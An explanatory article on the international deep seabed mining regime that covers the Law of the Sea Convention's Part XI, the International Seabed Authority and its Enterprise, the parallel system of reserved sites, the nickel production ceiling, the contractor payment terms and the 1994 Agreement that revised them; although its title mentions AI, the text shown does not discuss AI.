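# The deep seabed mining regime: an international mining company, state-sponsored firms, and what they suggest for AI

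## The deep seabed and the dispute over who should mine it

The deep seabed mining regime is the set of treaty rules for exploring and mining minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Most of the rules are in Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention) and in a 1994 agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The Convention calls this seabed and its subsoil the Area, and declares the Area and its minerals the common heritage of humankind, which means that no state may own them and that mining there must benefit humankind as a whole. It created the International Seabed Authority (the Authority), a treaty body in Kingston, Jamaica, to organise and control the mining. It also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, to work alongside state bodies and private firms. Twenty-five years after the Authority's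 first exploration contracts took effect, no one has mined the Area commercially.

### Nodules and where they lie

The dispute began over polymetallic nodules, dark, roughly potato-shaped lumps of metal oxide that lie loose or half-buried on the sediment of the deep ocean floor. The HMS Challenger expedition, a British research voyage, found the first in 1873. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, among other metals. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Arvid Pardo, Malta's UN ambassador, gave the highest contents known at the time as 57.1 per cent manganese, but only 2.9 per cent copper, 2.4 per cent nickel and 2.1 per cent cobalt. The Area also holds cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains and sulphides around hydrothermal vents, but most contracts are for nodules.

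Miners are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the equatorial Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis for the news outlet Mongabay, Alberts and Alegría count 17 of the Authority's exploration contracts there, covering 1.23 million square kilometres, about three times the size of California. Odunton (2012), then the Authority's Secretary-General, noted that the nodules lie about five kilometres down.

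Depth accounts for much of the cost. A miner has to drive a collecting vehicle over soft sediment under enormous pressure, lift the nodules through kilometres of water to a ship, carry them ashore and then separate several metals from one ore. A commercial operation would have to keep this equipment running for years, and even tests of it have been delayed. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026), extreme seas damaged China Minmetals Corporation's collector in 2025 before the crew could lower it to the seabed, and the company postponed its trial by a year. Another Chinese firm, Beijing Pioneer, postponed a joint test of a collector and a buffer station because the test was so complex. Germany's federal geoscience institute has moved a small collector test from early 2026 to 2027 or 2028, the Authority reported in May.

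The ecological effects of mining are harder to estimate than the engineering. A collector removes the nodules, on which some animals live, and the top layer of the seabed. It also stirs up a cloud of sediment that settles elsewhere. Nodules grow by millimetres in a million years, so a mined field will not regain them on any human timescale. Nobody knows well how far the harm would spread or how much of the other life would return. Critics warn of irreversible damage to some of the least understood ecosystems on Earth, while supporters argue that seabed mining can do less harm than mining on land. Settling the matter requires baseline data on what lives in each contract area. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a report on the July meetings, the chair of the Authority's expert commission praised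 some contractors' science as excellent but found that many need to explain better how their studies serve baselines and later impact assessments.

### From Pardo's speech to the Convention

For most of modern history no one needed rules for the deep seabed. Ranganathan's *Ocean Floor Grab* describes the older law as a principle of freedom, under which a coastal state controlled a strip of sea and seabed, usually three miles wide, and the rest was open to all. In 1945 President Truman claimed for the United States the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to the coast, and other governments then made their own claims. A 1958 convention tried to settle these claims by letting a state's shelf extend to a depth of 200 metres, or further out to wherever the depth allowed exploitation, so the legal limit could move seaward as technology improved.

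Pardo saw this as an invitation to carve up the ocean floor. In August 1967 Malta proposed a treaty and an international agency. Under the memorandum that the United Nations circulated, the agency would hold the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as a trustee for all countries, and the net financial benefits would go primarily to the development of poor ones. On 1 November Pardo presented the idea in a speech of more than three hours. He argued that without a treaty, the countries with the right technology would scramble for territory on a larger scale than the colonial powers had in Africa and Asia, and that an arms race would follow. He also warned that uncontrolled mining would depress the prices on which mineral-exporting countries depended, a fear that shaped the negotiations for the next fifteen years.

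Pardo based the speech on very large figures from a 1965 book by John Mero. Mero estimated that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years of consumption at the 1960 rate and enough nickel for 150,000 years, while known reserves on land held enough copper for 40 years and enough nickel for 100. Mining, shipping and processing would cost about $28.50 a ton, and the recoverable metal would sell for $40 to $100. Pardo argued that existing and foreseeable technology allowed large-scale mining within a decade. He was badly wrong about the timing, and no commercial operation has tested Mero's cost figure. Diplomats nonetheless spent the 1970s bargaining over revenue that they expected soon.

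The General Assembly took up the idea quickly. In 1969 it called on states to refrain from exploiting the seabed until an international regime existed, and on 17 December 1970 it adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration proclaimed the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind (the Authority now prefers "humankind") and called for a treaty with "appropriate international machinery". It did not specify what the machinery should do beyond giving effect to the treaty. Malta had asked for an agency to regulate mining, and neither its memorandum nor the declaration contained a plan for an international mining company.

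Developing states proposed that plan at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. They wanted the Authority, through the Enterprise, to be the only operator in the Area, with private firms admitted at most as its partners or contractors. They reasoned that if the Authority only issued licenses, the few countries that already had the ships and capital would keep the mining, the expertise and most of the profit, while poor countries would receive a fee. Land-based producers of cobalt, nickel and manganese, many of them in the developing world, also pressed for limits on seabed output. China sided with the developing states and rejected freedom of the high seas as a basis for mining.

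Industrial states wanted the Authority to work much like a registry. Any applicant that met published conditions could buy a licence and mine, and the Authority would keep the records and prevent overlapping claims. Their companies would risk the money, and these states did not want access to depend on the discretion of a body in which developing states had most of the votes, or on the goodwill of a competitor owned by that body. When President Nixon suggested in 1970 that coastal states administer part of the seabed as trustees, developing states denounced the plan as a land grab.

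The dispute rested on a disagreement about what it takes for humankind to benefit from the seabed. If a share of the money is enough, a registry that collects a good royalty will do, and it costs the international community almost nothing to run. If benefiting also means taking part in the mining, learning the technology and deciding how much metal reaches the market, royalties are not enough. Neither side could show that the 1970 declaration required its answer.

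In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, proposed a compromise that became known as the parallel system. States and companies would have assured access to part of the Area, the Enterprise would mine another part, and the United States would help the Enterprise obtain finance and technology. Each camp would see its own model used on half of the ground if it accepted the other's model on the rest. The conference did not agree on a seabed text that year, but the Convention eventually included the parallel system.

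The General Assembly had instructed the conference to put all matters of the law of the sea into a single convention. Delegations could therefore trade concessions on mining for gains on fishing zones or the passage of ships, but a government that objected only to the mining rules had to accept them or forgo the whole treaty. *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* cites the political scientist Susan Buck's judgment that covering the sea and the deep seabed in one treaty was a flaw, because they are quite different resources. Some industrial states were already preparing an alternative to the treaty. The US Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and other Western governments had done the same by 1985. The United States has never joined the Convention.

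### What common heritage means in law

The prohibitions are the clearest part of the principle. No state may claim or exercise sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state or private person may appropriate it. No one may acquire rights to its minerals except under the international regime. A company can therefore own the nodules it lawfully mines but not the field they came from.

The duties are looser. Activities in the Area must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard to the needs of developing states. All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes. They must share the financial and other economic benefits equitably and protect the marine environment. The 1970 declaration also requires each state to ensure that its agencies and the private parties under its jurisdiction comply with the regime, with liability for damage. This last duty led to the later rule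 that a company may enter the Area only if a government sponsors it.

The principle does not settle who should mine, what share of the proceeds counts as equitable, or whether anyone should mine at all. It was also unclear whether the principle had any force before a treaty existed, since the declaration referred to a regime "to be established". *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* sets out two American readings. The first is that the principle lacked precise legal content, so freedom of the high seas governed mining until the Convention took effect. The second is that American mining honours the principle, because all nations gain when the minerals reach the market. The objection that the principle lacked content was strong in 1970 but is weaker now that some 170 states have accepted detailed rules, though the United States still denies that those rules bind it.

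*International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage* (Galindo, 2026) traces how lawyers from 1967 to 1994 explained common heritage, sometimes in terms of development and a planned economy and sometimes in terms of the free market. Ranganathan is more critical and treats international administration as itself a form of seizure, which turned the ocean floor into extraction sites mainly for the benefit of a few states and corporations. The sums at stake remain hypothetical as long as nobody mines, but the list of contract holders gives her argument some support.

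### The Authority and its contracts in late 2026

All parties to the Convention belong to the Authority and sit in its Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget and elects the Council, the 36-member executive. Council seats go to large consumers of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, major exporters from mines on land, developing states with special interests, and a further group chosen for regional balance. The Council elects the 41 experts of the Legal and Technical Commission. They monitor contractors' reports and review each application for a plan of work, the programme of exploration or mining that becomes a contract, but the Council decides whether to approve it. The Council sends new regulations to the Assembly for approval. A Finance Committee advises on money, and a Secretariat under Leticia Carvalho of Brazil runs daily business and reviews each exploration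 contract with its holder every five years. The Enterprise is meant to be the Authority's operating arm, but it has only an interim director-general and no operations. Disputes go to a court outside the Authority, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

At the end of January 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force, 19 for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for crusts. Twenty-one state bodies and companies, known as contractors, held them. China sponsored five contracts, more than any other state. India, Russia and South Korea had three each, and Russia also backed a joint organisation with Cuba and four European states. Six small or developing states (Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands and Jamaica) sponsored one contract each. The total may rise, since the Commission reviewed an application from Impossible Metals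 Bahrain early in 2026.

An exploration contract gives its holder the right to survey and test, initially for fifteen years. Commercial mining, which the treaty texts call exploitation, needs a separate contract, and no company has yet applied to the Authority for one. The oldest explorers have kept renewing their exploration contracts instead. Interoceanmetal, the joint organisation that Russia backs, and the Russian company Yuzhmorgeologiya have held contracts since March 2001, and in March 2026 the Council approved a third five-year extension for them and four other contractors. Many contractors are also spending far less than they projected. They blame the lack of exploitation regulations, which the Council is still negotiating. The contractors have an interest in giving that explanation, and doubts about whether mining nodules would be profitable could produce the same pattern.

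By the end of July, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, while other members of the Authority complained of delay and wanted the regulations finished. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiary explores under Nauru's sponsorship, has applied to the United States government for a permit to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone rather than wait for the regulations.

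## The 1982 design: an international mining company beside sponsored firms

Kissinger's parallel system became law in Article 153 of the Convention. Annex III sets the terms for applicants and contractors, and Annex IV is the founding statute of the Enterprise.

The 1994 Agreement kept sponsorship and the divided site but removed the production ceiling, the compulsory transfer of technology, and most of the Enterprise's funding and privileges. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) prints the replacement provisions in bold within the 1982 text.

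### From application to contract

A company would normally begin as a prospector, which required no contract. It told the Authority roughly where it would work, promised in writing to follow the rules on training and environmental protection, and accepted checks on its compliance. Prospecting gave it no rights to the minerals, and several prospectors could survey the same area at once. The Authority took applications in the order they arrived, so a company could pay for a survey and then find that a rival had applied first.

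To apply, the company needed sponsorship from its state of nationality, or from every state involved if it was a consortium from several countries. If another state or its nationals effectively controlled the company, both states had to sponsor it. A sponsor was responsible for ensuring, within its own legal system, that the contractor complied with its contract and the Convention. It was not liable for the contractor's failures if it had adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures, a phrase the Seabed Disputes Chamber had to interpret in 2011.

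The company then had to pay a $500,000 fee and show that it had the money and technical skill for the work. The Authority would refund any part of the fee it did not spend on processing. The company also had to accept the Authority's decisions as enforceable, submit to its control, and agree to the rules on technology transfer. An applicant that left out any of these undertakings had 45 days to supply them.

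The Legal and Technical Commission, originally designed with 15 members, could base its advice only on the grounds in Annex III. The Authority had to approve a plan that met the requirements unless it overlapped an earlier application, covered an area that the Council had closed because of a risk of serious environmental harm, or gave one state too much of the seabed. Under this last test, a state's existing nodule contracts and either half of the proposed site could not together exceed 120,000 square kilometres, which was 30 per cent of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around that half. The Authority could also refuse a state whose contracts already made up 2 per cent of all the seabed still open to mining. It could waive both limits if it found no danger of monopoly.

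The Council had 60 days to act on the Commission's advice. If the Commission recommended approval, the plan was approved unless a Council member objected in writing within 14 days and alleged a specific breach of Annex III. A conciliation committee then tried to resolve the objection. If the objection remained, the plan was still approved unless the Council rejected it by consensus, not counting the states that had made or sponsored the application. A single friendly government on the Council could therefore save an application. Without a favourable recommendation, the plan needed a three-fourths majority, so ten of the 36 members could block it.

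The resulting contract gave the company the exclusive right to explore for and mine one category of mineral in its area, and neither side could revise it without the other's consent. The Authority could suspend or end it only for serious, persistent and wilful violations, or if the contractor defied a binding ruling. A company that had performed satisfactorily under an exploration-only contract had priority when it applied to mine the same area. Industrial states thus got much of the assured access they had wanted from a registry, although that access depended on the votes of 15 experts.

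### The divided site

Under Article 8 of Annex III, an applicant had to offer an area large and valuable enough for two mines. It divided the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gave the Authority all its data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose which part to keep for the Enterprise or for developing states. That part became a reserved area when the applicant signed its contract for the other one.

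The Convention set no fixed size for a site and left the Authority to work out how much ground a mine needs. Suppose a company offers 300,000 square kilometres. It must divide the area into two parts of equal value, which can differ in size. If the nodules in the west average 9 kilograms per square metre and those in the east average 6, and they are otherwise alike, the company can draw a western part of 120,000 square kilometres and an eastern part of 180,000. Each holds 1.08 billion tonnes of nodules. The Authority compares the company's maps, samples and measurements of nodule density and metal content, and reserves one part, say the west. The company signs a contract for the east.

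The company has a reason to draw the line fairly because it does not know which part it will keep. If the data show that one part is worth 60 and the other 40, the Authority can reserve the better one and leave the company with 40. An even division guarantees the company 50, the most it can be sure of getting. Two children sharing a cake use the same method when one cuts and the other chooses.

The method is weaker if the two sides value the ground differently. A company whose collector needs flat terrain could put the flattest ground in a part with slightly fewer nodules, expect the Authority to reserve the other part, and keep the one it wanted. Hiding data is less useful, because a company that makes a good part and a poor part look equal is as likely to lose the good one as to keep it, unless it can predict the Authority's choice. Article 8 gave the Authority another 45 days if it asked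 an independent expert to check whether the data were complete, but the article did not provide for an expert opinion on whether the two parts were equal.

The applicant paid for the survey of both parts. In the example, the company would have mapped and sampled 120,000 square kilometres that it could not mine. It probably could not recover this cost through lower payments to the Authority, because Annex III let a contractor deduct the cost of prospecting and exploring "the area covered by the contract", and the reserved part was outside that area. The Enterprise therefore received a surveyed site free. It could also apply for any other part of the Area without dividing it, but it would then have to find the nodules itself.

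The Enterprise had the right to decide first whether to mine each reserved area, alone or in a joint venture, and it could leave the area unused until it decided. If a developing state, or a company it sponsored and effectively controlled, wanted the area, the Enterprise had to decide within a reasonable time, and the applicant could proceed only if the Enterprise declined. Developing states later used this clause.

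### The Enterprise's advantages

Under Article 170, the Enterprise would mine, transport, process and sell its metal. The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* gave it a board of 15 members, elected by the Assembly and serving in a personal capacity. The Enterprise had to follow sound commercial principles and could not sell metal at non-commercial discounts. It ran its own operations, subject to the Assembly's general policies and the Council's directives. Like contractors, it needed the Council's approval for each mine, and it had to show that it could pay for and run the project.

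The member states were to finance one complete project, from exploration of the site to the sale of the nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They would provide half of the money as long-term, interest-free loans, each state lending in proportion to its share of the UN's regular budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and the states would guarantee that debt in the same proportions. The conference left the total for a preparatory commission to decide. If the first mine had cost $1 billion, a state that paid 10 per cent of the UN budget would have lent $50 million and guaranteed another $50 million. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, which Annex III applied to contractors' unrecovered costs, the interest-free loans would have saved the Enterprise $50 million a year.

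Each state had to deposit irrevocable promissory notes for its share of these loans within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force, or within 30 days of joining if that was later. Commercial lenders would be repaid first. If the contributions fell short, the Assembly could agree on measures to fill the gap, but only by consensus.

Article 5 of Annex III required every contractor to promise that, whenever the Authority asked, it would make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". Technology meant equipment, designs, manuals, training and the legal right to use them. The Enterprise would pay, usually for a licence, and could invoke the promise only if it found that it could not buy equally good technology on the open market on fair terms. If they disagreed about the price, either side could go to commercial arbitration.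 A contractor whose offer the arbitrators judged unfair had 45 days to improve it. A contractor that broke its promise risked a fine or the loss of its contract.

The duty also affected suppliers that had no contract with the Authority. If a contractor wanted to use another firm's technology in the Area and that technology was not generally on sale, it needed the firm's written assurance that the Enterprise could have the technology on the same basis. Otherwise, the contractor could not use it there. A developing state that applied for a reserved area could demand the same help from the contractor that had surveyed the area, unless the Enterprise had already asked that contractor for its technology. The promises lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the Enterprise still could not obtain the technology it needed to mine and process nodules, the Council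 or the Assembly could call together the states with access to it, and those states had to take effective measures to make it available.

A contractor owed the Authority $1 million a year from the day its contract took effect, and more once it was mining. The Enterprise would pay nothing and keep all its net income until it could support itself, for at most ten years after it began commercial production. The Convention also barred governments from seizing the Enterprise's property and allowed them to give it incentives that they did not give private firms.

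### The ceiling on nickel

Articles 150 and 151 responded to the fear that cheap seabed metal would ruin exporters on land. A company with an approved plan of work could not begin commercial production until the Authority issued a production authorisation. To apply, the company had to state how much nickel it expected to recover each year. The Authority had to issue the authorisation unless it would push total authorised nickel recovery above a ceiling based on the growth of world nickel consumption. This control would begin five years before the first commercial mine opened and could last up to 25 years.

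The calculation started from a trend line through the latest 15 years of consumption. Write T(*y*) for the value of this line in year *y*, and *p* for the year in which the first mine opens. The ceiling for year *y* was then

[T(*p* − 1) − T(*p* − 6)] + 0.6 × [T(*y*) − T(*p* − 1)].

Seabed miners could take all of the growth in demand over the five years before mining begins, but only 60 per cent of the growth after that. Miners on land would keep the other 40 per cent and all of their existing market.

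Suppose the trend line stands at 700,000 tonnes in the year before the control begins and rises by 3 per cent a year. Five years later it is at about 811,500 tonnes, so the first bracket is about 111,500. Adding 60 per cent of the growth in the first year of mining, about 14,600 tonnes, brings the ceiling to about 126,000. The Authority had to set aside 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise. No other operator could produce more than 46,500 tonnes a year, so the remaining 88,000 would have accommodated slightly fewer than two full-sized private mines.

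Slow growth would have been much worse for contractors. When the trend rose by less than 3 per cent a year, the formula used an assumed 3 per cent, but the ceiling could never exceed the trend's actual growth since the year before the control began. At 1 per cent growth from the same 700,000 tonnes, the ceiling in the first year of mining would have been about 43,000 tonnes. The Enterprise's 38,000 tonnes would have left about 5,000 for all the private miners together, too little for even one sizeable mine.

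If firms together applied to produce more than the ceiling allowed, they would compete for authorisations. The Authority would favour firms that were more likely to perform, would pay it sooner and had already invested the most in exploration. It would give priority to applications for reserved areas whenever fewer reserved areas than other areas were being mined. Firms that were not selected would have priority in later rounds.

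The ceiling applied directly only to nickel. Miners could recover copper, cobalt and manganese up to the amounts that came with their permitted nickel, whatever the demand for those metals. A country that depended on cobalt exports therefore had less protection than a nickel exporter. Under the Convention, the Assembly would also set up compensation or other assistance for developing countries whose export earnings suffered seriously because of seabed mining.

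### What contractors would pay

Article 13 of Annex III fixed the payments in the treaty itself. Within a year of starting commercial production, a contractor had to choose between a charge on the value of its metal and a smaller charge combined with a share of its profits. It would pay the $1 million annual fee only if the fee exceeded the production charge.

The plain charge was 5 per cent of the market value of the processed metal for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. Under the combined system, the charge was 2 per cent until the contractor had recovered its development costs with 10 per cent interest, and 4 per cent afterwards. The higher rate fell back to 2 per cent in any year in which it pushed the return on investment below 15 per cent. The Authority's share of the profits from mining rose with the return:

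| Part of the year's return on investment | Authority's share before the contractor recovers its costs | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 40 per cent |
| From 10 to below 20 per cent | 42.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 20 per cent and above | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

These shares applied only to the profits attributed to seabed mining, since much of the investment in a nodule project goes into ships and processing plants. For a contractor that produced mainly cobalt, copper and nickel, at least a quarter of its total net proceeds had to count as mining profit.

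Suppose a contractor sells $500 million of metal a year and has $200 million left after its costs, including the production charge. A quarter of its $1.2 billion investment, or $300 million, went into mining, so a quarter of the net proceeds, $50 million, counts as mining profit. That is a return of 16.7 per cent on the mining investment. Under the plain charge, the contractor pays $25 million a year for ten years and $60 million a year after that. Under the combined system, it pays $29 million a year until it recovers its costs, made up of a $10 million charge and a $19 million share of profits. After that, at the same net proceeds, it would pay $42 million a year. In an early year without profits, it would owe $25 million under the plain charge but $10 million under the combined system. A firm that doubted its prospects therefore had good reason to accept the profit share, even though the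 Authority would then inspect its accounts.

The Authority would first cover its own administrative costs from this income. It could then distribute the rest among states, compensate developing exporters or give money to the Enterprise, so contractors might help pay for a competitor that was exempt from the charges for up to ten years. Annex III set several objectives for the financial terms without ranking them, including "optimum revenues" for the Authority, attracting investment to the Area, and ensuring that the Enterprise could mine effectively at the same time as the contractors.

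### The review conference

The drafters did not expect the parallel system to last unchanged. Under Article 155, the Assembly would convene a review conference fifteen years after the first commercial production. The conference would examine whether the system had benefited humankind as a whole, whether miners had worked the reserved areas as effectively as the non-reserved ones, and whether anyone had gained a monopoly. It could change the system of exploration and mining, but it had to preserve the common heritage principle, the ban on sovereignty claims and the existence of the Authority.

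The states would first seek consensus. If they had not reached it after five years, three-fourths of the member states could adopt amendments during the next twelve months. A year after three-fourths had ratified them, the amendments would bind every member state, including those that had voted against them and never ratified. Contracts already in force would keep their terms. If the first mine had opened in 1990, the conference would have met in 2005, and from 2010 a three-fourths majority could have adopted amendments over the objections of the rest. The fifteen-year wait for the conference has not begun, because no commercial mine has opened.

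### The arguments over the design in 1982

Supporters based their case on ownership. Article 137 of the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* vests all rights in the Area's resources in mankind as a whole, with the Authority acting on its behalf. On this view, a company that mines the Area is using someone else's property, and the owner may set terms, keep part of the site and go into business itself. The idea of an active international agency was also older than the conference. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General in December 1968 to study international machinery that would promote exploration and exploitation of seabed resources in the interest of mankind.

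The second argument was about economic inequality. The United Nations introduction to the Convention describes it as an attempt at a "just and equitable international economic order" for the oceans. That language recalls the New International Economic Order, a 1970s campaign by developing countries for better terms of trade and more control over resources and technology. Galindo names it as one of the ideologies that shaped legal debate over the common heritage. Supporters could point out that formal equality with established mining companies would have done little for the Enterprise, which had no ships, engineers or credit. The loans, the technology and the ten years without charges would let it catch up, and both the technology provisions and the exemption from charges had time limits.

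Opponents of the design objected that the regulator would own one of the competitors. The Council would approve private companies' plans of work and also issue directives to the Enterprise, which might want to sell the same metals to the same buyers. Ranganathan quotes one critic, Ely, whose 1981 article "One OPEC is Enough!" warned of "a kind of supergovernment answerable to no one". That overstates the Authority's power under the text. Annex III barred the Authority from passing contractors' proprietary data to the Enterprise, except data on the reserved areas, and companies could take contract disputes to arbitration or the Seabed Disputes Chamber. However, the Chamber could not substitute its discretion for the Authority's or strike down the Authority's regulations, so a company had little recourse against a policy that was hostile but lawful.

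The rules on technology were the hardest to defend to a company that had developed its own equipment. The Enterprise itself decided whether the open market had failed to supply the technology, and the owner could dispute the price but not refuse the sale. Supporters could say that the price would be fair and that the duty to sell was a last resort. A company might still respond by spending less on research or by keeping its best equipment out of the Area. The Convention's only protection against either response was a duty to report major innovations.

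The ceiling set consumers against producers more than rich countries against poor ones. Article 150 called for both increased supplies to consumers and the protection of developing exporters from falling prices, and a limit on output helped the exporters but hurt consumers. Poor countries that imported nickel would also have paid higher prices. The best argument for the ceiling was that a sudden fall in prices would hurt a few countries very badly, while each consumer would gain only a little. Compensation could have dealt with those losses without limiting production, but the Convention left the amount and most of the funding to be decided later.

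Critics of the review conference objected that a state joining in 1982 accepted rules that three-fourths of the other members might rewrite decades later without its agreement. Supporters replied, in effect, that an arrangement for common property should not give permanent privileges to whoever had bargained well in the 1970s. The guarantee for existing contracts protected companies already mining, but a government still could not know what terms its next company would face.

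Reece Thomas (2024) writes in *Deep Seabed Mining* that many Western powers that were home to companies wishing to mine found Part XI unacceptable as drafted. The Enterprise needed the participation of these governments and firms most.

### What the Enterprise needed from its competitors

The Enterprise's advantages depended on one another. Without capital, it could not have commissioned a ship to mine its reserved area. Without access to technology, it would have had to develop a collector and a lifting system from scratch, several years behind its rivals. Without a surveyed site, it would have had to start by prospecting. The nickel reserved for it under the ceiling had value only if it had capital, technology and a site.

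The Enterprise also depended on industrial states and their companies for sites, money and technology. Companies surveyed the sites, and the Enterprise gained reserved areas only when a company signed a contract. The largest contributors to the UN budget would provide most of the loans and guarantees. If states that paid 40 per cent of the budget had stayed outside the Convention, about 40 per cent of the money would have been missing, and a single objection in the Assembly could have stopped the other members from covering the gap. Contractors had to hand over only the technology they used in the Area, so the Enterprise could not obtain a working system until a rival had one.

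An industrial state could therefore weaken the Enterprise by not joining the Convention, and the terms meant to help the Enterprise gave such states a reason to stay out. Supporters could reasonably reply that without those terms, half of each site would be held for a company unable to mine it. Annex III avoided part of this difficulty by allowing the Enterprise to form a joint venture with a contractor, who would bring capital and equipment and transfer technology on terms the two had agreed. The Convention made joint ventures optional, but in 1994 the member states required the Enterprise to start with them.

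## The 1994 Agreement: what industrial states rejected and what replaced it

In 1982 the United States had already asked for most of the changes made in 1994. President Reagan ordered a review of the draft Convention in March 1981, soon after taking office. In a statement of 29 January 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted most of the draft but set six objectives for the part on seabed mining. The treaty should not deter mining. It should assure qualified companies access to the minerals without letting the Enterprise monopolise them. Each member state's say in decisions should reflect its interests and financial contributions. No amendment should bind a country that had not approved it, which in the United States required a Senate vote. The treaty should not set undesirable precedents for international organisations. It also had to be likely to win Senate approval, which in Reagan's view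 ruled out the compulsory transfer of private technology and any funding for national liberation movements.

American delegates returned to the conference but won few of these points. On 30 April, 130 countries voted for the Convention, four voted against it, including the United States, and 17 abstained. Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign. He noted in his statement (Reagan Library, 1982) that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product and paid more than 60 per cent of the contributions to the UN. His list of problems closely followed the January objectives. He also conceded that demand for metals did not yet justify mining the seabed, and that it was unclear when it would.

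If no American company was about to mine, commercial interest alone does not explain the refusal. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the president of the conference, told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that the administration's "pragmatic conservatives" had lost to its "ideological conservatives", who believed that the United States could look after its interests without the UN. Koh was defending a text he had helped to negotiate, but the administration did vote no even though the conference had just guaranteed mining rights to six consortia already exploring the seabed. The administration could reasonably have answered that it was easiest to reject a bad precedent before anyone had money at stake.

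Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union were also unlikely to join unless the seabed rules changed. The Convention would take effect a year after its 60th ratification. By May 1992 it had only 51, nearly all from developing countries.

### What had changed by 1990

The International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of the negotiating papers, explains most clearly why both sides were ready to negotiate. Metal markets had been in recession for most of the 1980s, and private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped. Governments no longer expected commercial mining before the twenty-first century.

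The slump also reduced the number of mines that the nickel ceiling would allow. In the late 1970s, nickel consumption was growing by about 4 per cent a year, and the formula would have allowed eight to ten mines by 2000. Growth averaged 3.7 per cent a year from 1965 to 1979 but only 1.6 per cent from 1972 to 1986, and at that rate the formula would allow about two. Even delegates who had wanted a ceiling agreed that this one had become tighter than its drafters intended.

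The end of the Cold War weakened the case for central planning. The Convention had offered contractors a choice between two payment systems, and in 1991 the negotiators agreed that the changes in Eastern Europe had removed the historical reason for having two. Many developing countries were themselves moving towards markets. If the Convention took effect without the industrial states, they and the other remaining members would also have to pay for the Authority, a tribunal of 21 judges and the Enterprise's first mine.

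### How the consultations worked

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, invited about thirty governments to an informal meeting on 19 July 1990. The United States attended despite its initial scepticism. Britain listed seven difficulties with the seabed rules, and by the end of the second meeting, in October, the group had listed nine: the cost to member states, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference, technology transfer, the production ceiling, the compensation of exporters, the financial terms of contracts and the environment.

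The participants kept no official records. The UN Secretariat circulated unnumbered notes that set out each problem and a possible solution, so delegates could explore compromises without committing their governments. This suited governments that had taken firm public positions, but it left no authoritative account of why they settled on particular words. The informal format also kept most developing countries out of the first six meetings. When Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the next Secretary-General, opened the talks to all delegations in 1992, the participants had to go through every issue again. There were fifteen meetings, and between 75 and 90 delegations attended the later ones.

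The negotiators worked out fairly detailed solutions for costs, the Enterprise, voting, the review conference and technology. They agreed only on principles for the ceiling, compensation and financial terms, because they saw no sense in writing detailed rules for an industry that did not exist. They dropped the environment from the list because they no longer considered it controversial, though few delegates to the Authority would agree today.

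In August 1993 officials from eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, circulated an anonymous draft known as the Boat Paper, which quickly became the text everyone worked from. On 16 November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, which gave the negotiators a year to finish. They left the two hardest questions until April 1994: whether groups made up mainly of developing states should have the same blocking power in the Council as the industrial groups, and what event would bring the Enterprise into operation. Russia reserved its position at the last meeting because the draft omitted some of its proposals. On 28 July the UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

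### Costs and the Enterprise (sections 1 and 2)

The changes are in the nine sections of the annex to the *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities. Many of the changes are short sentences stating that a given article of the Convention "shall not apply".

Section 1 scaled the Authority down. Member states would set up its bodies only as the work required them, and the Legal and Technical Commission would perform the duties of the Economic Planning Commission until the first mining contract. The UN paid the Authority's running costs at first, and the Authority's members paid them afterward.

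Section 1 also set exploration contracts at fifteen years. A contractor can extend its contract by up to five years at a time if it has made an honest effort but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. Every application must now include an assessment of the likely environmental impact and a programme of baseline studies.

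The Agreement gave early explorers easier terms. Pioneer investors, which had registered their sites with the commission preparing for the Authority, could turn their existing plans into contracts without a new review of the merits. Other early explorers, mainly the Western consortia, counted as financially and technically qualified if their sponsoring states certified that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, a tenth of it on the site they were applying for. If a state whose company intends to mine asks for mining regulations, the Council has two years to complete them.

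Section 2 removed states' obligation to finance the Enterprise's first mine and left them with no obligation to finance any later one. Until the Enterprise operates independently, the Authority's Secretariat performs its functions under an interim director-general, studying markets, technology, data on the reserved areas and possible joint ventures. When the Council approves another operator's mining plan or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise, it must consider making the Enterprise independent, and it must do so if joint ventures would be commercially sound. The Enterprise must begin mining through joint ventures.

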